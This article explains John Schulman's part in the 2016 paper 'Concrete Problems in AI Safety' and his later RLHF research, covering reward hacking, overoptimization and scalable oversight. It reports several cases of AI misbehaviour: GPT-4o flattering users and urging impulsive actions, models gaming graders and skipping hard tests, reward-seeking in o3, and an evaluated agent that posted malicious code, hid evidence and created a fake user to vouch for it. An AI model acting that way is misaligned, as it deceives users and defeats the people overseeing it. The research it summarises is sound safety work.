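# John Schulman and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016)

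## The 2016 paper and what is known of Schulman's part in it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data rather than follow hand-written rules. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. They described five ways a learning system can cause unintended harm, reviewed earlier work on each, and proposed experiments. John Schulman, the fifth listed author, later led the work at OpenAI that used human judgments to train ChatGPT, and met several of the same problems in practice. His contribution to the 2016 paper is harder to establish.

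### Schulman's career and his views on safety

Schulman studied physics at Caltech and went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience. His last laboratory rotation was with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. He told Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley, that Abbeel's helicopter-control and towel-folding projects had interested him. He soon switched to computer science, and UC Berkeley dates his PhD under Abbeel to 2016. He worked on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score from a reward function. Researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule that turns situations into actions. Schulman is best known in the field for two algorithms that improve a policy in small, controlled steps: trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). When the podcast TalkRL interviewed him in 2022,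 practitioners were still using PPO in roughly its original form.

Schulman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before he finished his doctorate. According to a biography from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, he led the creation of ChatGPT at OpenAI and, from 2022 to 2024, co-led the team that prepared models for release. The biography dates from his next job, at Anthropic, and lists among his interests "scalable oversight", which is also the name of one of the five problems in the 2016 paper. By September 2026 he was chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, and Patel (2026) introduced him by that title in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

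Schulman talked about safety at some length on Manifold, a podcast that the physicist Stephen Hsu hosted with Corey Washington, in an episode Hsu announced on 8 August 2019 (Hsu, 2019, *Manifold Episode #16*). He recalled that near the end of graduate school he was choosing between an existing research lab and a start-up in something like robotics. He already knew some of the people who were putting OpenAI together, partly through friends at Berkeley and partly through "initial meetings about AI safety". He was therefore discussing AI safety before OpenAI existed and before the 2016 paper came out.

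When asked what AI safety is, Schulman said it means making sure AI systems do what people want instead of behaving in unexpected and dangerous ways. He added that one can optimize for something that seems reasonable and still get an unwanted result. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a wrong objective in a similar way, though by 2019 many people in the field would have said the same.

Schulman described himself as "maybe less worried about nightmare scenarios than most people", and said he thought more about what human life would mean once machines were smarter than humans. He hoped people were already intelligent enough to build a safe general-purpose AI, and thought they probably were. When the hosts raised weaponized robots, he replied that physical machines are hard to produce at scale. He worried more about software on the internet, because it can break into other systems and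 copy itself any number of times.

Two of Schulman's examples in the interview touch on problems from the paper, though he offered both as reasons to want algorithms that learn from less experience. In the first, OpenAI had trained a program to play the video game Dota by having it play against itself. The program beat the world champions, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, some skilled and tenacious players found weaknesses and learned to win. The second was a real robot that falls a hundred times while learning to walk and is probably broken by the time it can. In the paper's categories, the Dota case would be a problem of unfamiliar inputs and the robot a problem of unsafe exploration. Schulman never mentioned the paper in the interview.

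### What the paper set out to do

Much of the public debate about AI accidents in 2016 concerned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human and the subject of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Amodei and colleagues thought that a productive discussion didn't need such extreme cases, which could make it speculative and imprecise. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and would still matter as systems grew more capable. Olah (2016) made a similar case in Google's announcement of 22 June, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and that the concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research. He granted that the five problems were "minor issues today".

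Amodei gave his own account that August in an interview published for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He had trained speech recognizers that did very well on clean, unaccented speech and terribly on accents or background noise. He looked for research on failures like this and found a fair amount, but it was scattered across largely unconnected parts of the literature, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and found them thought-provoking but too far from the systems that people were building. He wanted to work in the "middle space" between the two.

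Amodei and colleagues define an "accident", the paper's central term, as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective function, take too little care with the learning process, or make other errors in implementing a machine learning system. An objective function is the formula that scores how well a system is doing, such as the share of words a speech recognizer gets right or the share of games a Go program wins. The definition excludes deliberate misuse. They also set aside privacy, fairness, security and economic effects, though they support work on all of them.

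"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, so that maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More training cannot fix this, since the system is already doing what its score rewards. In other cases the designer knows the right objective, or can at least consult a person about each situation, but frequent checks are impractical. The system then has to extrapolate from a few checks and may do so badly. Finally, the objective may be correct but the learning process may fail because the training data are too few or badly chosen, or the model is too simple to represent what it needs to. In Conn, Amodei compared this to a child who is learning about the world in a perfectly sensible way but has never touched a stove.

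An imaginary robot that cleans an office illustrates all five problems:

| What went wrong | Problem | How the robot shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that makes the cleaning faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Rewarded for an office free of messes, it switches off its own vision |
| Objective too costly to check | Scalable oversight | It must treat a stray candy wrapper and a stray cellphone differently without asking about every object |
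| Faulty learning process | Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Faulty learning process | Distributional shift | It applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The categories overlap in practice. If the true objective is hard to check, a designer will train on a signal that is easier to measure, such as visible dirt, which makes both side effects and reward hacking more likely. Amodei and colleagues make this point, and it matters for later work because training on human feedback also uses an easily measured signal in place of a judgment that is hard to obtain.

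The authors pointed to three trends as reasons to start work on these problems in 2016. RL, which ties a system's behavior closely to its surroundings, was becoming more promising. Agents and environments were growing more complex, which gave agents more things to damage and more ways to game their rewards. Systems were also gaining autonomy. A program that only makes recommendations to a person can do limited damage, while one that runs an industrial process can do harm before anyone can correct it. The authors thought that side effects and reward hacking might have received so little study because earlier agents and environments were simple. That is plausible, but with so little earlier work to draw on, the paper offered sketches of solutions to these two problems more than tested methods, as the authors acknowledged.

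### Who did what

The paper has no statement of individual contributions, so the evidence of who did what is indirect. The title page lists Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Schulman of OpenAI, and Dan Mané of Google Brain. Asterisks mark Amodei and Olah as equal contributors. The order is not alphabetical, so it may mean something, but nobody has explained it.

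Statements from that summer agree with the asterisks. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), an announcement dated 21 June, Christiano and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described the work as "led by Google Brain researchers". The Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016) calls Amodei the lead author. In Conn, Amodei named Olah as "my main co-author" and listed the other four, including Schulman, as collaborators who shared the same general perspective. He said that they all worked together and spent a good deal of time on the paper, which suggests that the other four were not named just as a courtesy, but he did not say who wrote which parts.

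The text shows the influence of other authors more clearly than Schulman's. Amodei and colleagues credit informal writing by two of the authors as inspiration, and the reference list identifies it as Steinhardt's 2015 essay on long-term and short-term challenges in AI safety and Christiano's blog *AI Control*. The section on scalable oversight "draws heavily" on an essay by one of the authors, and the footnote links to Christiano's blog. The discussion of distributional shift mentions one author's experience with speech recognition and cites a paper that Amodei led. It also draws on Steinhardt's research into estimating a model's error rate without labeled data.

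"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites only one piece of Schulman's own research among its 170 references, his 2015 paper on generalized advantage estimation. The citation accompanies a proposal in the oversight section to train a model that predicts reward and use its predictions wherever the true reward is missing. "Concrete Problems" notes that many RL methods already fit something that closely resembles such a predictor, gives Schulman's paper as an example, and concludes that the proposal may be "eminently feasible".

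His method clarifies the remark. Improving a policy requires estimating whether an action turned out better than usual. A second learned function, V, provides the baseline by estimating the total reward still to come from a situation s. If an action earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the surprise is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is a number between zero and one that discounts later rewards. Generalized advantage estimation adds up these surprises over the following steps, with smaller and smaller weights, and training makes the action more likely if the total is positive. V resembles the proposed predictor, but it forecasts a sum of future rewards rather than the reward of a single moment. The citation ties Schulman's earlier work to an idea that became central to his later career, but it does not show that he wrote the passage, since any of his co-authors could have cited a well-known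 paper by a colleague.

The other trace is OpenAI Gym, a free collection of test environments for RL algorithms that OpenAI released in 2016 and that Schulman co-wrote. According to OpenAI, some of the problems were already being added to Gym when the paper came out. Christiano and Brockman did not name the environments or the people who built them, so it is unclear whether Schulman worked on those additions. He was also the only author to give OpenAI as his affiliation, though Christiano did a small part of his work on the paper as a contractor there.

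No remark by Schulman on the paper has been found. He did not mention it in a long TalkRL interview about human feedback and the alignment of AI with human wishes. In that interview, he volunteered a correction about his part in another paper, the 2022 work on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. His name is one of twenty on that paper, but he said "I wasn't a core contributor" and explained that he had mainly helped with the RL infrastructure and some details of the training. His role in the 2016 paper could have been similarly limited or much larger, and the record gives no basis for deciding which or for attributing any section to him.

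### From reward functions to human feedback

Schulman's later work is much better documented. On TalkRL he said that GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had impressed him with how smart it was, and that the next challenge was to make such models useful. An RL algorithm needs a reward function. A programmer can write one for a video game, but can't write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so people have to judge the system's output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those judgments into a reward.

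It begins with people showing how to do the task, for instance by writing good answers to questions, and the language model learns to imitate them. The model then produces pairs of answers, and people say which of the two is better. In one OpenAI project a single comparison might take half an hour. The raters also scored qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but those scores hardly helped, so the method used only which answer won, one bit of information per comparison. Schulman worried less about random disagreement among raters than about biases they share. For example, people often prefer longer answers, and a model that learns from their choices becomes long-winded unless the instructions to raters guard against it.

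The comparisons train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. It can then score any number of new answers without human involvement. In the 2016 paper's terms, it is a quick substitute for an objective that takes too much time or effort to check every time. In the last step, RL proper, the language model acts as the policy and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO shifts the policy toward higher scores. A simpler alternative leaves the policy unchanged, samples many answers to the same question, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

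One round of fitting a reward model and running RL is often not enough. The reward model learned from an earlier policy's answers, and after some RL the new policy writes different ones, which the reward model may score inaccurately. The policy has also begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Schulman described fixing this by collecting fresh comparisons on the new answers, refitting the reward model, and running RL again.

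## Wrong objectives: reward hacking and side effects

Exploiting a reward model's mistakes is an example of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues use the term for a clever, easy solution that maximizes the objective as written but defeats the designer's intent. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its vision so that it sees no messes, leaving the office dirty. Negative side effects also come from a wrong objective, but they occur because the objective leaves something out. A robot might knock over a vase while cleaning the office because its objective gives the vase no weight.

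### Side effects and the impact penalty

A designer can subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but the robot can also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. If the objective leaves out the rest of the room, the robot has reason to damage it for even a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, since the existing state of a place may reflect what people want. They also hoped for a remedy that would work across tasks, because knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning.

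"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers an impact penalty as one remedy for side effects. The agent's score becomes its task reward minus a penalty for changing the environment, and the designer has to define "change". The simplest measure is d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the present state s_i and the initial state s_0. Suppose a worker puts a coffee cup on a desk that was empty when the robot started. The distance from s_0 grows and the robot loses points. It can regain them by taking the cup away, or avoid the loss by keeping the worker from the desk. Because the measure doesn't separate changes the agent caused from other changes, the agent resists them all, including those made by people and those that would happen naturally.

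A better version compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive. The cup is on the desk in both cases, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Passivity is hard to define, though, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do damage. The result also depends on how the program represents the world. A spinning fan could count as a constant environment or as one that never stops changing.

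The authors also considered penalizing an agent's potential influence, so that a cleaning robot would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure called empowerment captures how precisely an agent's actions control its future, but it doesn't capture well how large their effects are. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts as one bit of influence, because the agent can only press it or not. Penalizing empowerment could also lead an agent to destroy a vase, since that removes the option of breaking it later. The authors suggested starting with toy rooms in which an agent moves a block among vases whose positions change each time.

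"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested leaving the agent uncertain about its reward and having it assume that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. The host of TalkRL asked Schulman about a similar idea from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on his doctoral committee, who thinks powerful agents should stay uncertain about what people want. Schulman agreed, and said uncertainty would make agents more cautious, so that they would "not disturb anything that might be important to us". He saw RLHF as a practical way toward this, but the connection is looser than he made it sound. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score with no margin of error, so the score alone does not make a policy cautious where the reward model is unreliable.

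### Six causes of reward hacking

One could blame each reward hack on a careless designer. Amodei and colleagues thought it more useful to look for general causes, and named six:

| Cause | How it leads to reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The reward depends on what the agent perceives, so the cleaning robot can close its eyes |
| Complicated systems | More code and more available strategies make an exploitable bug more likely |
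| Abstract rewards | A neural network has to judge an abstract concept, and some inputs fool it |
| Goodhart's law | A measure stops tracking success once an agent optimizes it hard; a robot that earns reward for using bleach pours it down the drain |
| Feedback loops | The measure amplifies itself; popular ads get larger type, which brings them more clicks |
| Environmental embedding | A physical device computes the reward and the agent can tamper with it, or coerce a person who supplies it |

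"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also sketches ten defenses against reward hacking. Capping the reward rules out rare, enormous payoffs but doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes. Combining several rewards helps unless one behavior exploits them all. A "trip wire" is a deliberate weakness that developers monitor to catch an agent exploiting it, though a capable agent might recognize the trap. Designers could also train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, which stops the agent from influencing it but prevents later corrections. A single round of RLHF works this way. Schulman's practice of collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model makes corrections possible again.

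### Reward models as proxy objectives

RLHF combines two of the six causes of reward hacking, abstract rewards and Goodhart's law, because a neural network supplies the reward and training strongly optimizes for it. On the TalkRL podcast, Schulman said the resulting errors are worse than the usual errors on unfamiliar inputs, because training in effect searches for the reward model's mistakes. He called the answers it finds "targeted out of distribution examples".

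The raters' taste for long answers is a simpler case. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), Patel asked Schulman why chatbots were still so wordy. Schulman suggested that labeling bias might be part of the reason. He added that developers tended to train on one message at a time, which makes a short reply that asks a clarifying question look less complete than one that covers every possibility. But he also thought that people do like bullet points and big dumps of information, and he could not say how much of the style was an artifact of training. It is therefore unclear to what extent, if at all, verbosity is a reward hack.

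In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Schulman (2023) described the problem generally. The true objective is hard to compute, so developers build and optimize a proxy objective, a "locally-valid approximation". He described RLHF as "a chain of approximations", each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. Raters' choices approximate users' wishes, and the reward model's scores approximate the raters' choices. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those the raters compared, which is a reason to keep the policy near its starting point.

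The usual RLHF objective does this with a penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer π writes, r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the starting model. To get the KL divergence, one takes an answer from π, divides the probability π gives it by the probability π₀ gives it, takes the natural logarithm, and averages over many answers. The result, measured in nats, is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π₀. The penalty resembles an impact penalty with a safe policy as its baseline, except that it measures changes in the model's output rather than their effects on the world.

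### The 2022 overoptimization experiments

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who heard the ICML talk, wrote about it in *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. By his account, Schulman used "overoptimization" for the case where optimizing a proxy first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. Schulman and two other OpenAI researchers had already measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), where they studied how far one can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse.

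Answering this with human raters would have taken too many expensive judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, in place of the humans. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of its 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Since the gold model could score any answer without human raters, they could track the proxy score and the "true" score together.

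The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d now stand for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the gold score R, measured as the gain over the starting policy:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes the loss that later overtakes it. As the proxy reward model grows, b shrinks, so the policy can move farther before the gold score drops.

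With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 0.75 at d = 1 and a peak of 1 at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers to the same prompt, so someone sampling in the ordinary way would be more likely to overshoot the peak a little than to lose the whole gain.

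With the same two numbers, the RL formula peaks near d = 20, or about 400 nats. The comparison is only illustrative, because each method has its own fitted coefficients, but in the experiments RL did use far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for both the improvement and the decline. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting policy, while each RL step starts from wherever the last one ended. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare amounts of optimization across methods. They also pointed out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Empowerment has the same weakness, because it counts the power button as one bit of influence.

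The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random error in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better in true quality. Choosing high scorers therefore still improves quality, but by half as much as the scores suggest. For quality to decline, the relation between score and quality has to change as the policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues thought this kind of change mostly accounted for b, and took the smaller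 b of larger reward models as a sign of greater robustness.

At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty's effect resembled stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings, and they switched the penalty off in their other RL experiments. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its recent versions. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but the researchers did not know why.

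More data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The paper also estimates the gain from refitting the reward model between rounds of optimization. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d and the coefficients stay the same, the final score rises by b d log k. In the worked example, using four rounds instead of one would raise the RL score at d = 20 from about 5 to about 12. Gao and colleagues had not tested those assumptions, and the formula must fail at some point as the rounds get shorter.

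### How far the results carry over

Lambert was frustrated that public research on overoptimization relied on simulated reward models, which he doubted would ever match the ones behind products like GPT-4 and Claude. He also called KL divergence a proxy measurement on top of a proxy objective. The first objection is serious, and Gao and colleagues had partly anticipated it. Their gold and proxy models might make correlated errors, and the setup leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. They cited an earlier experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model that imitates raters would not reveal that error. Lambert reported with surprise that Schulman was "pretty convinced" by the scaling laws, but Schulman's confidence adds little to the evidence because he was judging his own paper.

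Later work supports the general shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. The RL formula also fit the results for these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only cause.

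Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much preference data a given amount of optimization requires. They replaced the penalty with a budget, maximizing the proxy score while keeping the KL divergence at or below K. With M comparisons, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, but raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The formula closely fit their experiments, which used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but the gold model, with 70 billion parameters, was again a simulation.

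### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

A case involving real users occurred at OpenAI in 2025, after Schulman had left the company. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

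The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This fits Goodhart's law. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a model can also earn approval by agreeing with people. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem, and some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". The company decided to release it anyway because users reacted favorably in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. These checks had some of the same weakness as the training, since users' approval was also part of what the model had trained on. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its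 training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery.

In the 2024 interview with Patel, Schulman said that RLHF felt "very safe" because the model was only trying to write a message that would please a person and cared about nothing else in the world. He was talking about whether a model might turn against people, which GPT-4o did not do, but the update showed that a model can also do harm by trying to please them.

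### Automatic grading and reward-seeking

Human preferences are only one source of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically, for instance by running tests on code. These checks don't depend on a reward model's prediction of what a rater would prefer, so a program can't pass merely by sounding persuasive. It can still pass without doing what the designer wants, because the tests cover only part of that. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares bad incentives in AI training to "teaching to the test". *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a coding model that might learn to mark difficult tests as ones to skip.

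Schulman expected longer tasks to change a model's incentives. He told Patel that a model carrying out a long series of actions with tools might have reason to do "a lot of wacky things" on the way to its final result. He found it hard to see why a model would take over the world to code an app, since the task is fairly well specified. An instruction such as "make money" worried him more, because a model might behave nefariously to achieve it. He wanted developers to test for misbehavior when training models on long tasks, but in 2024 he saw no immediate cause for alarm, because models still struggled to do anything coherent over long periods.

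Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research studied a related tendency that they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether the grader is a person, another model or a program. Such a model need not reward-hack, since it will be honest if it believes that the grader rewards honesty. A model can also reward-hack by habit, without any idea of a grader. As Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that tries to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

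To tell them apart, the team changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on texts with these preferences reversed. They then measured how much more often the first copy wrote list comprehensions than the second. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over that of users or leadership. The opposed preferences mattered because a model that had only read that graders like list comprehensions might assume that users like them too.

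The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then could not finish its task without it. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. As a check, the team measured a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run without safety training, so it does not show how strongly released models seek reward. It does give reason to doubt good results on safety tests,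 since a reward-seeking model would try to pass them.

Gao and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem. They thought 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could do so.

Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and helped invent RLHF, gave a much darker assessment in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as meaning that AI systems with their own goals would be in control and people could not stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, connects the warning to training that rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and to signs that they are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, also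 reports him saying that models can recognize a test and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants.

Christiano's main example came from a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainers got in its way, it hid evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. This shows that an agent will deceive people to finish a task, but not that reward hacking in training taught it to. In the 2016 paper's terms, the behavior looks at least as much like a side effect as like reward hacking, because the agent pursued its assigned goal in a way that harmed people the goal may never have mentioned.

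Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

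## Costly feedback, unsafe exploration and unfamiliar inputs

Better graders are hard to build partly because careful judgment takes a lot of time. A person could judge how well a robot had cleaned an office by inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting the intended behavior when the true objective takes too many resources to check often. Developers fall back on signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy.

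### Learning from a few rewards

The main proposal for scalable oversight was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, or complete attempts at the task, but its performance on all of them counts. The aim is for the agent to learn almost as fast as if it saw every reward. Running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on only the episodes with visible rewards would usually be very slow. Amodei and colleagues were most interested in a version in which the agent chooses which rewards to ask for.

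One way to do this is to use the reward predictor for which the paper cited Schulman's earlier work, and to give less weight to its uncertain predictions. A cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a detailed human evaluation, and later that visible dirt is a predictor that is even easier to check. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that this would discourage concealment, because if the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer predicts the real reward and the robot loses a signal it needs. That argument holds only if the occasional thorough inspection includes looking under the rug.

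"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible on a random 10 percent of episodes. It then proposed Atari video games in which an agent would get a few direct reward signals and otherwise rely on the score displayed on the screen. The designers could make this a safety test by letting the agent alter the displayed score without changing the real one, or by requiring it to pause the game to see the score.

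A year later, two of the 2016 authors, Christiano and Amodei, helped to carry out a version of this plan with human judges. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, hid the reward from the agent altogether. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed better behavior. A reward predictor learned from their choices while the policy trained on its predictions. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over the two clips, the predictor's probability that a person prefers the first is

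e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the predictor to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. They trained several predictors and asked people about the pairs for which their predictions differed most. This was a crude way to let the agent choose its questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

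With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard RL algorithm that could see the score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment needed half an hour to five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

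The experiments also showed why feedback has to continue during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Schulman's later practice of collecting fresh comparisons between rounds of RL addresses the same weakness.

Schulman was not an author of the 2017 paper, but the researchers used his algorithm TRPO to train the policies on the robotics tasks, and a different algorithm for Atari. The reward predictor kept changing as people answered, so they wanted methods that could work with changing rewards. The only setting they adjusted was TRPO's bonus for varied behavior, because TRPO's small steps can leave an agent exploring too little when the reward function changes. The use of TRPO doesn't show who first had the idea for the project.

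### Judging answers on unfamiliar subjects

Far fewer people can judge a paragraph on an unfamiliar point of science or history than can tell whether a robot has done a backflip. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues tried to make a language model's answers easier to check by having it cite sources. Schulman is on record as one of four people who jointly led the project, ran the data collection and experiments, and wrote the paper. The acknowledgments credit Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project, and Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models.

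The model, a version of GPT-3, used a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and then it wrote an answer based on the quotations. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Schulman told TalkRL that the raters didn't necessarily know anything about the topics, and that judging the answers without citations would have been really hard. The raters checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and did not have to research whether it was true. People preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time.

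Comparing WebGPT's answers took raters far longer than judging video clips. Schulman said of the project that half an hour of a rater's work might yield one bit of information. That was slower than the average of about ten minutes reported by Nakano and colleagues, which works out to roughly 3,600 hours for their 21,500 comparisons. Training treated "much better" and "better" as the same rating, though it did count ties. Schulman found it frustrating that the raters' other scores added so little, and thought it should be possible to do better.

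Citations also lead raters to judge whether sources support an answer instead of whether the answer is true, which is harder to judge. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. One remedy they suggested was debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides of a claim.

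### Using AI to help the raters

Schulman said on TalkRL that supervising a model is fairly straightforward while it is at or below human level, but becomes hard when a task requires many kinds of technical knowledge. He and his colleagues were exploring a setup where one model answers a question, a second critiques the answer, and a person judges the answer after reading the critique. He returned to the idea at the end of his 2023 ICML talk, where, as Lambert reported in Interconnects, he proposed that AI should help human labelers produce more and better labels.

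The proposal depends on models finding real flaws in work that people struggle to judge. The person still makes the final choice, so the critic doesn't have to weigh an error against an answer's merits. But a mistaken critique could lead a rater to reject a good answer, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may not notice the mistake. Human judgment is also inconsistent. WebGPT's raters agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time, even with citations to check.

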